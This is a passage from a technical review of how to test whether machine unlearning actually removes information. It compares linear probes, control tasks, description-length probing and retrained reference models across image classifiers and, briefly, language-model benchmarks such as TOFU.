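where φ_r gives the retrained model's features. The scores are the same because W(φ_r(x) + z₀) = Wφ_r(x). Such directions are plentiful in practice. A ResNet-18 has 512 features in its last hidden layer and only ten scores for CIFAR-10, so at least 502 independent directions have no effect on the output.

For example, suppose two models have only two features, f₁ and f₂, and dogs are the forgotten class:

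| Images | Retrained model | Unlearned model |
|---|---|---|
| Cats | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Dogs | (1, 0) | (1, 2) |
| Horses | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) |

In both models, the final layer gives "cat" the score f₁, "horse" the score −f₁ and "dog" a constant −5. Both models therefore classify every dog as a cat and give it the same scores. A probe on the unlearned model can pick out all the dogs with the rule f₂ > 1, but no probe can do this on the retrained model, because dogs and cats have the same activations there.

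Yong and colleagues also prove that a linear function w · φ(x) detects the shift whenever w · z₀ isn't zero. But the shift doesn't always help the probe. If the retrained model had placed dogs at (1, −2), the same shift would have moved them onto the cats, and the probe would have done worse on the unlearned model.

Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026), in *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, explain why real unlearning methods may leave the features of a forgotten class intact. Late in training, the features of each class gather around their mean, and the class's row in the final layer points in the same direction as that mean. Gao and colleagues prove that if the means stay fixed, unlearning class k with the negative gradient method gives

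w_k = −(1 − γ)μ_k, with 0 < γ < 1

where μ_k is the class mean. The row now points directly away from the images it used to recognise.

In one experiment on CIFAR-10, seven unlearning methods could change only the model's final layer. All seven brought accuracy on the forgotten class to 0.01% or less and kept accuracy on the other classes above 93%. The features entering that layer were unchanged, so a probe on them would have given the same result as before unlearning.

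### Choices that affect the result

A probe on an early layer may succeed whatever the network has learned, because the first layers stay close to the image itself, which contains everything needed to recognise a dog. Yong and colleagues used the similarity score CKA to compare several CIFAR-10 models with a retrained one at four depths. At the first three, even the original model scored about 0.9, and the methods differed clearly only at the last hidden layer. Layers this similar probably also give similar probe accuracy, though the study didn't measure it. A tester who tries several layers and reports the highest accuracy should do the same for the retrained model.

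The probe can separate the forgotten class from everything else, or it can choose among all the classes. In the first design, a probe that never answers "dog" is right on 90% of CIFAR-10 images, and a probe that never names the forgotten class is right on 99% of CIFAR-100 images. The tester can avoid this misleading accuracy by using equal numbers of images from the forgotten class and from the other classes, or by reporting accuracy on each group separately. The choice of comparison images also matters, because almost any trained network can separate dogs from trucks, while separating dogs from cats takes more specific features.

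A probe that chooses among all classes has to make the harder distinctions too. But it can gain accuracy on dogs by labeling many cats as dogs, so the tester also needs to measure its accuracy on the retained classes. In the retrained CIFAR-10 model of Gao and colleagues, accuracy on the retained classes fell from 94.74% to 90.49% when a probe for all ten classes replaced the model's final layer.

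The meaning of a high probe score depends on how many labelled images of the forgotten class the probe is trained on. A probe trained on all 5,000 training images of a CIFAR-10 class can score well by combining general features that are only weakly related to the class, but a probe trained on five can score well only if the class is already easy to separate. Plotting accuracy against the number of images shows both cases.

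Regularisation, meaning any restriction that keeps the probe simple, can bias a comparison between models. If unlearning made all the features ten times smaller, the probe would need weights ten times larger to produce the same scores, and the penalty λ‖A‖² would be a hundred times higher. Rescaling each feature to the same variance before fitting avoids this.

Stopping early has a similar effect, because small features also make the probe learn more slowly. Yong and colleagues trained their probe for ten epochs at a learning rate of 0.001, so their result partly measures how fast the probe learns. *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning* (Habbati, Merlo and colleagues, 2026) used logistic regression, the standard method for a linear classifier. On the forgotten CIFAR-10 class, probes on retrained ResNet-18 models scored 45.14% in the first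 study and 91.8% in the second. The networks were also trained differently, so the probes may not explain the whole gap. Still, a higher score for the unlearned model than for the retrained one is meaningful only if both get the same probe.

The probe should be tested on images it wasn't trained on. With 512 features and a bias, a linear classifier can fit any two-way labelling of up to 513 images, unless their feature vectors are affinely dependent. High accuracy on a few hundred training images therefore doesn't show that the features contain information about the labels. Memorisation is less of a danger with 50,000 images, but Yong and colleagues measured their probe's accuracy on the forget set after fitting it to the full training set, which includes the forget set. Gao and colleagues used test images.

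### Class centres and prototypes

A simpler readout doesn't fit any weights. The nearest-class-centre rule, which Gao and colleagues use alongside the probe, averages the features of each class and gives every image the label of the closest average:

ŷ(x) = argmin_k ‖φ(x) − μ_k‖

Expanding the square shows that this is the same as choosing the class with the largest value of μ_k · φ(x) − ½‖μ_k‖². The rule is therefore also a linear classifier, but its weights are the class means, whereas a probe's weights can take any values.

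This difference can change the result. Suppose two images of the forgotten class have features (0, 1) and (4, 5), and two retained images have (4, 3) and (8, 7). The class centres are (2, 3) and (6, 5). The rule gets only half the images right, because those at (4, 5) and (4, 3) are each closer to the other class's centre. A probe can separate all four by checking whether the second feature is larger than the first. A probe's success therefore shows that a flat boundary can separate the class from the others, but not that the class forms a compact group, as success with the rule would.

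Few-shot prototype recovery applies the same rule with very few images. Habbati and colleagues average the features of five images from the forgotten class and count how many of the class's other images the rule assigns to that average. They repeat this with five random draws. On CIFAR-100, even an untrained network recovered 22.4% of the images, presumably from colour and texture, so a low score doesn't show that the model has learned anything about the class.

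Prototype recovery and probing can give conflicting results for the same models. Habbati and colleagues compared SalUn with random-label unlearning restricted to the early layers. On CIFAR-100, the two methods' probe accuracies differed by 0.3 percentage points, but prototype recovery was 59.0% for the early-layer version and 25.5% for SalUn. SalUn's recovery was close to the retrained model's, which was about 25%, but its probe accuracy was about five points higher than the retrained model's.

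Prototype scores are also noisy. For some CIFAR-100 classes, recovery after the same method varied by 20 to 44 points between random seeds. Habbati and colleagues estimate that they would have needed about 40 classes, instead of ten, to show that two methods were equivalent to within five points.

### Retraining the final layer on the retain set

A tester who doesn't want to use the forgotten images can retrain only the final layer on the retain set and check whether the forgotten class reappears. Habbati and colleagues include this test but call it a weaker attack and expect it to recover 0%. Training on the retain set only lowers the forgotten class's score, as it does in a model retrained without that class.

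Gao and colleagues trained only the final layer of the original model on the retain set. Its accuracy on the class fell from 93.98% to 0.00%, although its features hadn't changed. A failure on this test therefore doesn't show whether a model has lost the class or still has every feature it used to recognise it.

### When the probe learns the task itself

A probe may predict a label well because the features make the label easy to read, or because the probe learned to predict it from its own training examples. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to estimate how much the probe can learn by itself. They studied ELMo, an early language model, with probes that predicted each word's part of speech. For the control task, they gave each distinct word the same random tag wherever it occurred. A probe can predict these tags only by memorising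 which word has which tag.

They define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task:

| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, restricted to rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The four probes are almost equally good at the real task, but the large nonlinear one can also memorise nearly all the random tags. This supports using linear probes, although even the plain linear one got 71.2% of the random tags right. Training on fewer sentences also increased selectivity on this task. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not consistently increase it.

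Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% and 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4, compared with 26.0 on the first). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to identify the word itself, which helps the probe memorise.

A control task for a forget set needs labels that carry over from the training images to the test images. If a tester gave each image its own random label, no probe could predict the labels of new images better than chance. *Refit the Probe* (2026) reports chance-level accuracy for controls that shuffle labels between whole sequences. On a two-way task, control accuracy stayed between 49.8% and 50.2%, while the real probes were almost perfect. Such a control is useful for detecting leaks between training and test data, but it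 doesn't measure how well a probe can memorise.

A tester could cut several crops from each image to stand in for the repeated occurrences of a word, which images otherwise lack. The tester would give all crops of an image the same random label, train the probe on some of them, and have it predict the labels of the rest. The probe's accuracy on the remaining crops would measure how well it can memorise individual images from their features.

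When the probe predicts which images were in the forget set, another useful control is to shuffle the labels "forgotten" and "not forgotten" within each class. If most of the forgotten images are airplanes, a probe can do well just by detecting airplanes, and it will do equally well after the shuffle. Only accuracy above the shuffled-label result can come from something specific to the forgotten images. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses an equivalent control when probing language-model activations from different positions in a chain of reasoning. Position alone partly predicts the label, so the control shuffles the real labels among activations from the same position.

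The tester still has to compare the unlearned model with a retrained one, for instance with

(A_u − C_u) − (A_s − C_s)

where A is the accuracy on the real labels, C is the accuracy on the control task, and the subscripts u and s stand for the unlearned and retrained models.

Subtracting the control accuracy may remove part of the residual information that the tester is looking for. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that features can't contain information about random labels. Its probing method reached 74.48% accuracy on a control task, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on the real task, although other results in the paper suggested that the method learned little by itself. Features that identify each word also contain the information needed to look up its random tag. Similarly, a model that has memorised particular forgotten images may keep their features distinct,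 which would make the control task easier and increase the accuracy being subtracted.

### Measuring the cost of learning the labels

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replace accuracy with the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. In their online code, the sender and receiver train the same probe as they go. The first t₁ labels cost log₂ K bits each, where K is the number of possible labels. Both sides then fit a probe to those labels and use its predictions to encode the next block, refit it on everything sent so far, and continue. The total is

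L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ_i log₂ p_i(next block of labels)

where p_i is the probability from the probe fitted to all earlier blocks. A label that the probe predicts with confidence costs almost nothing. If the features make the rule obvious, the probe finds it early and the total is small.

In one comparison, a probe on ELMo's lowest layer predicted random tags with 96.3% accuracy and real parts of speech with 93.7%. But the random tags took 302 kilobits to send, compared with 173 for the real ones. The probe needed many more examples to learn the random tags. Voita and Titov found the same pattern with a second code, which sends the probe's weights explicitly. Their code-length results changed little across ten probe settings, whereas accuracy depended on the setting.

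For a forget set, the tester would send the labels "dog" and "not dog" once with each model's features. In this invented example with 160 images, the first ten labels cost one bit each, and the later blocks cost the following average number of bits per label:

| Labels sent | Unlearned model | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|
| 11–20 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| 21–40 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| 41–80 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 81–160 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
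| Total, with the first ten | 29 bits | 57 bits |

By the last block, both probes predict equally well, so a test of final accuracy would find no excess. The code is 28 bits shorter for the unlearned model because its features let the probe learn the class from fewer images. Measuring code length resembles a relearning test with the network frozen and progress counted in labelled examples instead of steps. It needs no threshold, since the total length includes every stage of learning. The order of the images affects the total, so the tester should average over several orders.

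On average, the bits saved can't exceed the mutual information between the labels and the features. A short code therefore shows that the features contain at least that many bits of information about the labels, but a long code may only mean that this kind of probe couldn't use the information.

### Single images from a retained class

Label probes work best for class unlearning, where the retain set has no images with the forgotten label. In example unlearning, a probe will label most of the deleted images correctly even on the retrained model's features, so only unusual images can reveal much difference between the retrained and unlearned models. Held-out relearning has the same limitation.

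The tester can instead train the probe to distinguish deleted images from images of the same class that were never in the training data. The probe must be tested on deleted images it wasn't trained on, because it could perfectly separate a hundred deleted dog images from a hundred new ones by memorising them. This test works only if training on images shifts their features in a similar direction. If the network instead stored information about each image through a change specific to that image, the probe would fail on the held-out images even though the information was still there. Similarly, fine-tuning on some facts can't reveal others that are hidden separately in a model.

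## What do probes find in a model that never saw the forget set?

A linear probe can separate a class from the others even if the network never trained on it. Suppose a network trained without airplanes uses one feature for wings to recognise birds and another for metal surfaces to recognise ships and cars. Airplanes activate both features strongly, while every other class activates at most one. A probe can then find the airplanes by adding the two features and setting a threshold. The network learned the features from the retain set, and the probe learned to combine them from its own labelled images, so the probe's success is not evidence that the network retained anything about airplanes.

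Gao and colleagues' figures show how large this effect is. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 from random weights, so no pretraining on related images could help. Each class served in turn as the forget set, and they trained the probe on all ten classes using the full training set. The table gives accuracy on test images, averaged over the ten forgotten classes, and the excess relative to the retrained model's 77.35%. It includes two methods not yet described. UNSIR trains the model on noise designed to damage its recognition of the class, then repairs it on retained images. SVD suppresses directions in the activations that are specific to the forgotten class, without further training.

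| Model | Output, forgotten class | Probe, forgotten class | Excess | Probe, retained classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.98% | 94.02% | +16.67 | 94.02% |
| Retrained | 0.00% | 77.35% | – | 90.49% |
| SalUn | 0.00% | 92.57% | +15.22 | 93.05% |
| Random labels | 0.00% | 92.49% | +15.14 | 92.65% |
| UNSIR | 0.48% | 85.29% | +7.94 | 89.71% |
| SCRUB | 0.00% | 74.79% | −2.56 | 91.71% |
| Negative gradient with retain-set training | 0.00% | 67.09% | −10.26 | 92.14% |
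| SVD | 0.00% | 61.80% | −15.55 | 90.44% |

A network that never trained on the class has a probe accuracy 2.6 points higher than SCRUB's models, which score about three quarters, so raw accuracy alone doesn't show that SCRUB's models retained information about the class. The 2.6-point difference may be chance, because SCRUB's scores varied between classes with a standard deviation of 8.0 points.

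For SalUn and random labels, by contrast, the excess is about 91% of the original model's, so unlearning hardly changed how well a probe can separate the class. General features can't account for this excess, since the retrained models had them too.

The negative gradient models scored 10 points below the retrained ones. A likely reason is that the method mixed the forgotten images in with the others more than leaving them out of training would have. General damage is unlikely, because the probe did better on the retained classes of these models than on those of the retrained models. A score below that of the retrained models is also a departure from retraining, and it could reveal which class the owner had removed.

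### When the original model scores lower

The table shows probe accuracy on the forgotten classes when Gao and colleagues ran the same experiment on CIFAR-100, removing either one class or ten.

| Model | One class | Excess | Ten classes | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 85.20% | – | 60.94% | – |
| Original | 75.00% | −10.20 | 75.90% | +14.96 |
| Random labels | 79.00% | −6.20 | 72.08% | +11.14 |
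| SalUn | 77.80% | −7.40 | 72.66% | +11.72 |
| SCRUB | 72.40% | −12.80 | 66.92% | +5.98 |
| Negative gradient with retain-set training | 67.20% | −18.00 | 62.32% | +1.38 |

With one class removed, SalUn shows no excess and would pass by the usual rule, but so would the original model, which was trained on that class. A test that the original model passes can't show that an unlearning method removed anything, so the original model is a necessary control alongside the retrained one.

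Part of the reversal may be chance. CIFAR-100 has only 100 test images per class, so the retrained models' ten-point lead amounts to about ten images per class. Gao and colleagues averaged over five classes, and the original model's scores on those classes had a standard deviation of 11.6 points.

The probe may also favour the forgotten class in a retrained network. A network places the images it trained on close to their class means, while new images scatter more widely. The probe on a retrained network therefore learns from tightly grouped retained images and scattered forgotten ones, and may assign a large region to the forgotten class. It would then classify more of that class's test images correctly, but mislabel some retained-class test images that fall in the region. The probe's accuracy on the retained classes is consistent with this. It was 74.09% for the retrained models and 74.53%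 for the original, a difference of about 44 of the 9,900 test images.

The retrained model's score depends heavily on what remains in the training data. CIFAR-100 divides its classes into groups of five related classes. When one class is missing, the other four in its group stay in the retain set, and the network learns from them most of the features needed to recognize the missing class. Each ten-class forget set consisted of two entire groups, so no closely related classes remained. The probe also had to tell the ten missing classes apart, which the network had never been trained to do. The retrained model's score fell to 60.94%, and all the methods in the table then showed a positive excess.

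Two results also reversed on CIFAR-10 when Gao and colleagues removed three classes instead of one. The retrained model's score fell to 67.33%, and the excess became +10.9 points for SCRUB and +6.6 for negative gradient. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the retrained model scored 30.36% on twenty missing classes, compared with 66.08% for the original. SalUn, random labels, SCRUB, UNSIR and negative gradient all had an excess between 24 and 31 points. Removing several related classes is therefore a much more sensitive test than removing one.

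Pretraining can remove nearly all of the probe's sensitivity. Gao and colleagues also fine-tuned vision transformers pretrained on ImageNet. For the retrained models, they excluded the forgotten CIFAR-10 class only from fine-tuning, and a probe still scored 97.71% on it, compared with 98.17% for the original models. The difference is less than half a point, so the probe can't distinguish complete retention from complete forgetting.

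### How the final layer hides a class

A probe can recover classes that a model no longer predicts. Gao and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the model's features and its final layer, which they call feature-classifier misalignment. They start from neural collapse, the late-training pattern described earlier in which features gather at their class means and the rows of the final layer align with those means. Under full neural collapse, the class means, measured from their common centre, also have equal lengths and are equally far apart, and the network's predictions match the nearest-class-centre rule.

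Now suppose unlearning changes only the final layer. Under the negative gradient method, the forgotten class's row then points directly away from its mean μ_k. Gao and colleagues also prove that the row of each retained class i becomes proportional to αμ_i + βμ_k, with α and β between 0 and 1, so it tilts towards the forgotten class.

A case with three classes shows the effect. Let the means for dogs, cats and horses be vectors of length 1, spaced 120 degrees apart, with dogs as the forgotten class. Before unlearning, each image scores 1 for its own class and −0.5 for the others. Suppose the dog row becomes −0.5μ_dog, the cat row 0.8μ_cat + 0.3μ_dog, and the horse row 0.8μ_horse + 0.3μ_dog. The scores are then:

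| Images | Dog score | Cat score | Horse score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs | −0.50 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| Cats | 0.25 | 0.65 | −0.55 |
| Horses | 0.25 | −0.55 | 0.65 |

The model now labels every dog as a cat or a horse but still gets all the cats and horses right. The dogs' features haven't changed. If a probe turns the dog row back to μ_dog, dogs again score 1 for their own class and −0.1 for the others.

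To measure misalignment in real networks, Gao and colleagues use the distance

‖ w_k/‖w_k‖ − (μ_k − μ_G)/‖μ_k − μ_G‖ ‖

where w_k is the row for class k and μ_G is the average of the class means. The distance is 0 when the two directions agree and 2 when they are opposite. After unlearning on CIFAR-10, it had grown considerably for the forgotten class and changed little for the retained ones. In a run with random labels, the model's accuracy on airplanes dropped to nearly zero within a few iterations, while probe accuracy stayed high throughout.

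The explanation assumes that the class means stay fixed. If the features hadn't moved, accuracy under the nearest-class-centre rule would have stayed at the original model's 93.99%. In the paper's own results, it was 93.70% after SalUn and 80.25% after random labels, but only 55.30% after SCRUB and 52.00% after negative gradient, compared with 47.06% for the retrained model. Misalignment alone can therefore explain the result for SalUn but not for negative gradient, the method the theorem describes.

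The centre rule also reverses the sign of two results. SCRUB and negative gradient were below the retrained model on the probe, but under the centre rule they are 8.2 and 4.9 points above it. Scoring below the retrained model on one readout therefore doesn't show that a method removed more than retraining would.

Misalignment alone is not a sign of failed forgetting either. A retrained model had no training images of the missing class to pull that class's row towards its mean, so there is no reason for the two to be aligned.

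### Beating the retrained model

A high probe score is not enough to show that unlearning failed, because a probe can also score high on a model that never saw the forget set. In Gao and colleagues' retrained models, a probe reached 77.35% on CIFAR-10 and 85.20% on CIFAR-100. They take the high probe scores as evidence that current methods "often fail to remove information from the hidden representation space". For data deletion, this conclusion is well supported for SalUn and random labels on CIFAR-10, but not for SCRUB when a single CIFAR-10 class is missing, or for any method when a single CIFAR-100 class is missing.

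They acknowledge the retrained model's scores and attribute them to the transferability of features, but don't subtract them as a baseline. Instead, they judge methods mainly by raw probe accuracy and look for methods that score lower than retraining. This changes the goal from undoing the influence of data to removing a concept. A retrained model that can still separate the class is not a good enough standard for that goal.

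For this goal, they propose a class-mean classifier. At the start of each epoch, the procedure averages the features of every class, including the forgotten one, subtracts the overall mean, and scales each result to length 1. These vectors become the rows of the final layer, which stays frozen while the chosen unlearning method trains the rest of the network. The forgotten class's row always points at its current mean, so the method can lower accuracy on the class only by changing the features.

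This works well with UNSIR. Probe accuracy on the forgotten CIFAR-10 class fell to 31.16%, 46 points below the retrained model's, while accuracy on the retained classes was still 91.63%. The other methods benefited less. In 11 of the 30 combinations of method and forget set in Gao and colleagues' table, the class-mean version has higher probe accuracy than the retrained model, although they write that it is consistently lower. For example, the class-mean version of random labels has a probe accuracy of 85.71% on CIFAR-10.

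The models also still predict the class. Their output accuracy on it was 80.70% with random labels, 33.78% with SCRUB and 12.91% with UNSIR, because the final layer still contains a row built from images of the class. An owner could reduce this accuracy to zero by deleting that row as a last step.

### Why two retrained models differ by 32 points

Yong and colleagues ran a similar probe on ResNet-18 models trained on CIFAR-10, but their retrained model scored only 45.14% on the forgotten class. Compared with this much lower reference, most methods appear to have retained a great deal of information about that class. This comparison adds Boundary Shrink, which moves the boundary between classes so that forgotten images fall on the wrong side, and POUR-P, a version of POUR-D that changes only the last hidden layer.

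| Model | Probe, forgotten class | Excess | Probe, retained classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.20% | +53.06 | 98.11% |
| Retrained | 45.14% | – | 98.26% |
| SCRUB | 46.02% | +0.88 | 98.08% |
| Boundary Shrink | 49.38% | +4.24 | 85.19% |
| UNSIR | 54.18% | +9.04 | 23.91% |
| SSD | 70.24% | +25.10 | 97.37% |
| POUR-D | 70.24% | +25.10 | 96.50% |
| Amnesiac | 74.68% | +29.54 | 97.45% |
| POUR-P | 83.38% | +38.24 | 98.10% |

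The two papers' appendices suggest several differences in setup that could explain the different reference levels, but some of these should have had the opposite effect. Yong and colleagues pretrained their networks on CIFAR-100, which should have made an unseen CIFAR-10 class easier to separate, and tested the probe on its own training images, which should have raised its accuracy. Gao and colleagues did neither and still found a much higher score.

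The choice of class can't explain much of the gap either. Yong and colleagues appear to have used airplanes, while Gao and colleagues averaged over all ten classes, whose scores had a standard deviation of only 4.6 points. The 45.14% score is about seven standard deviations below that average.

The most plausible cause is how the probe was fitted. Yong and colleagues trained theirs only briefly, which may be enough for the retained classes, which the network has already placed in separate directions, but not for the forgotten class, for which the probe has to learn a new combination of features. Gao and colleagues list hyperparameters for every unlearning method but none for the probe, so the two fits can't be compared directly. Habbati and colleagues got a much higher score with logistic regression, which also supports this explanation.

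In Yong and colleagues' retrained model, the probe missed over half of the forgotten class but was as accurate on the other classes as with the original model. In Gao and colleagues' retrained models, it found most of the forgotten class but was 3.5 points less accurate on the others than with the original model. Averaged over all ten classes, the probe's accuracy was lower on the retrained model than on the original by 5.2 points in one study and 4.8 in the other. The total number of extra errors is therefore similar in the two studies, which differ mainly in which classes have them. The choice of test images may explain some of this difference, because retained images that the network trained on lie close to their class means and are harder to mistake for the forgotten class than unfamiliar images are.

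Other differences could also contribute in ways that are hard to predict. Yong and colleagues trained their networks for up to 50 epochs, while Gao and colleagues used up to 200 for the retrained models, with random cropping and flipping. Fitting both kinds of probe to the same networks would show how much the choice of probe matters.

Until then, the reference from one study shouldn't be used to judge the unlearned models of another. Amnesiac's 74.68% is 29.5 points above one retrained score but 2.7 points below the other. Comparing models within one study is safer because they share the same probe. The large positive excess for SSD, POUR-D and Amnesiac is still evidence of retention, though it may partly reflect how quickly the probe can learn the class.

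Yong and colleagues retrained ten models for their other tests but give a single probe score for retraining, without a range. The missing range matters most for SCRUB, whose excess is less than one point. UNSIR's excess of 9 points is also hard to interpret, because the probe got only 23.91% of the retained images right. The method had therefore badly damaged the features, and a probe on such features may reach 54% on one class by overusing its label.

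Measuring a model's overall similarity to retrained models can't replace probing, as POUR-P shows. Among the seven methods, its features were the second most similar to those of the retrained models on the forget set, with a CKA score of 0.627, yet it had the highest probe accuracy on the forgotten class. Both results are possible because a probe needs only one direction that separates the class from the others, whereas CKA compares how all the images are arranged in feature space.

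### Subtracting the reference

In *Do Vision Models Truly Forget?* (2026), Yu, Zeng and colleagues include the subtraction in their measure. They study vertical federated learning, in which several parties hold different data about the same examples, such as different parts of an image. Each party computes activations from its own data and sends them to the party that holds the labels and the final classifier. The recipient can fit a probe directly to these activations, so changing the final classifier offers no protection.

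Their probe only has to decide whether an image belongs to the forgotten class. With φ for the activations and Y_u for the set of forgotten labels, they define

LPR(M) = max over linear h of P( h(φ(x)) = 1[y ∈ Y_u] )

Δ = LPR(M_u) − LPR(M_s)

LPR stands for linear probe recovery, M_u is the unlearned model, and M_s is the retrained model. The term 1[y ∈ Y_u] is 1 for images of the forgotten class and 0 for others. A positive Δ indicates that the forgotten class is easier to separate from the others in the unlearned model than in the retrained one. The probe is a logistic regression with a fixed penalty, and random guessing scores about 50%.

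Boundary unlearning, the approach behind Boundary Shrink, gave the most informative results. It reduced the models' output accuracy on the forgotten class to 0% on all three datasets below, which include chest X-rays and brain scans. The results are averages over three random seeds.

| Dataset | Probe, retrained | Probe, unlearned | Δ | Retained accuracy, retrained | Retained accuracy, unlearned |
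|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 82.8% | 86.8% | +4.0 | 89.7% | 47.4% |
| Brain tumour MRI | 79.8% | 88.1% | +8.3 | 99.1% | 72.4% |
| COVID-19 X-rays | 79.2% | 94.7% | +15.4 | 92.8% | 77.9% |

On the X-rays, a shorter run gives stronger evidence. After one epoch of unlearning, the model still had 89.3% accuracy on the retained classes, and Δ was +15.9 points. Δ was even larger, about 17 points, for SSD and for fine-tuning on the retain set, but those models still labelled over 90% of the forgotten class correctly, so it was clear without a probe that they hadn't forgotten it.

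Yu and colleagues also computed a separability score that doesn't depend on fitting a probe:

F = ‖μ_u − μ_r‖² / (tr Σ_u + tr Σ_r)

Here μ_u and μ_r are the mean features of the forgotten and retained images, and tr Σ_u and tr Σ_r are their total variances. On the X-rays, F was nearly four times as high after boundary unlearning (0.115) as in the retrained model (0.031). This difference supports the probe's result and can't come from stopping the probe's training too early.

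Some unlearned models had a negative Δ because their features were badly damaged. On CIFAR-10, UNSIR's Δ was −13.3, but its accuracy on the retained classes had fallen to 23.3%. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, negative gradient had a similar negative difference in probe accuracy, but its retained accuracy was almost intact. Retained accuracy is therefore needed to tell whether a negative difference involves general damage.

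Small values of Δ are unreliable. Yu and colleagues report two experiments in what seems to be the same two-party CIFAR-10 setting. One method designed for federated learning had a Δ of −0.8 in one experiment and +1.2 in the other. A difference of a point or two therefore can't establish either retention or excessive forgetting.

They also tried to detect individual forgotten images after removing a random 5% or 10% of the training data. Probe accuracy stayed near 50% for every method and for the retrained model, and they conclude that linear probes are unsuitable for checking the deletion of individual examples. The experiment's design may partly explain this result. If the probe compares forgotten images with retained ones, as in the class experiment, then the original model trained on both groups, and training would not have taught it to separate them even if it memorized every image.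 The comparison described earlier, with images that were never in the training data, avoids this problem.

### The Information Difference Index

Jeon and colleagues subtract the retrained model's result at every layer instead of only the last, and they use mutual information instead of accuracy. Let Z_ℓ be the activations at layer ℓ, and let Y be the label to forget, such as whether an image belongs to the forgotten class. The information difference of the unlearned model u from the retrained model r is

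ID(u) = Σ_ℓ [ I(Z_ℓ^u; Y) − I(Z_ℓ^r; Y) ]

The Information Difference Index (IDI) divides this by the same sum for the original model o:

IDI = ID(u) / ID(o)

An index of 1 means the unlearned model retains as much information about the label as the original, and 0 means it has only as much as the retrained model. Jeon and colleagues call a negative index "over-unlearning". The division makes results easier to compare between datasets, because the original model always scores 1.

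In this invented example, one image in ten belongs to the forgotten class, so the label carries at most 0.47 bits:

| Model | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Sum of differences | IDI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.32 | 1 |
| Retrained | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.18 | 0 | 0 |
| Unlearned, A | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.38 | 0.24 | 0.75 |
| Unlearned, B | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.12 | 0 | 0 |

Model A has kept three quarters of the extra information. Model B gets an index of 0, the same as retraining, although its second layer has as much information as the original model's. Its third layer has less than the retrained model's, and the two differences cancel. Jeon and colleagues interpret an index of 0 as complete removal, which is safe only if the difference at each layer is also close to zero.

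Jeon and colleagues report that the index measures unlearning effectively across various datasets and architectures. However, mutual information in a deep network has to be estimated, and an estimator trained on labelled examples can underfit, as a probe can.

Gao and colleagues object that the index requires a retrained model, which takes a lot of compute to train. Applying the same formula to their probe accuracies for a single CIFAR-10 class gives 0.91 for SalUn and −0.15 for SCRUB, which seems reasonable. For a single CIFAR-100 class, however, the original model scores 10.2 points below the retrained one, which a tester would miss without retraining. Dividing by this negative excess reverses every sign, so negative gradient, 18 points below the retrained model, would score 1.76, as if it had retained more than the original. The index is only meaningful when the original model clearly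 exceeds the retrained one, so a tester should report both models' raw values with it.

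## How do the tests work on language models?

Measuring the excess over a retrained model requires that model, which usually doesn't exist for a large language model. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) cites a cost of more than $100 million for training GPT-4 once. Even with unlimited compute, testers would struggle to decide what to leave out of the training data. The labels in an image dataset identify which pictures show dogs, but a fact about a famous person can appear in thousands of documents, sometimes only by implication, so deleting one news article doesn't remove the event it reports from the data.

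Scoring also changes because a language model outputs text instead of a classifier's label, which is either right or wrong. A wrong answer in text can share many of its words with the right one.

### Stand-ins for the retrained model

One stand-in uses TOFU, a benchmark of 4,000 questions about fictitious authors, with answers written by GPT-4. The tester makes the original model by fine-tuning a pretrained model on all 4,000 questions, and the retain-only model by fine-tuning another copy on the 3,600 left after removing those about 20 of the authors. The retain-only model is therefore trained on the same kind of question, but on nothing about those 20 authors. Lu and colleagues trained one from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 in about 20 minutes, so training ten would take only a few hours.

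Both copies share the same pretraining, so the comparison covers only what fine-tuning added. Deeb and Roger warned that unlearning can look more robust on facts learned in fine-tuning than on knowledge from pretraining.

For knowledge from pretraining, the closest stand-in is a model pretrained on filtered text. The English-only model that Lee and colleagues compared with their formerly bilingual one is a small example. The result depends on the filter. If the filter misses relevant passages, the reference model will have learned some of the material, which hides part of the unlearned model's excess over it. If the filter removes harmless text on neighbouring subjects, the reference model lacks background and learns the material slowly, so the excess looks too large.

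A third option is to teach a released model some invented facts, make it unlearn them, and compare it with the original released model. Deeb and Roger did this with invented birthdays. The tester doesn't have to train a reference model, but the original model hasn't practiced the question format, so it may improve more slowly for that reason alone.

| Stand-in | What the comparison can support | Main weakness |
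|---|---|---|
| Model fine-tuned on the retained part of invented data | Claims about deleted fine-tuning examples | Doesn't cover knowledge from pretraining |
| Model pretrained on filtered text | Claims about a topic or skill | The filter may remove too little or too much |
| Released model before it learned invented facts | Claims about what the test data reveal | No practice with the question format |

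The choice of reference model depends on the purpose of unlearning. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026) classes TOFU and the news part of MUSE, a benchmark of memorised articles and books, as closer to data deletion, and WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge, as capability removal. A retain-only model therefore suits TOFU and the news part of MUSE, while WMDP needs a model pretrained on filtered text.

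### A wrong answer can score 0.37

Lu and colleagues score answers by ROUGE-L recall. This is the length of the longest sequence of words that the model's answer and the true answer share in the same order, divided by the length of the true answer.

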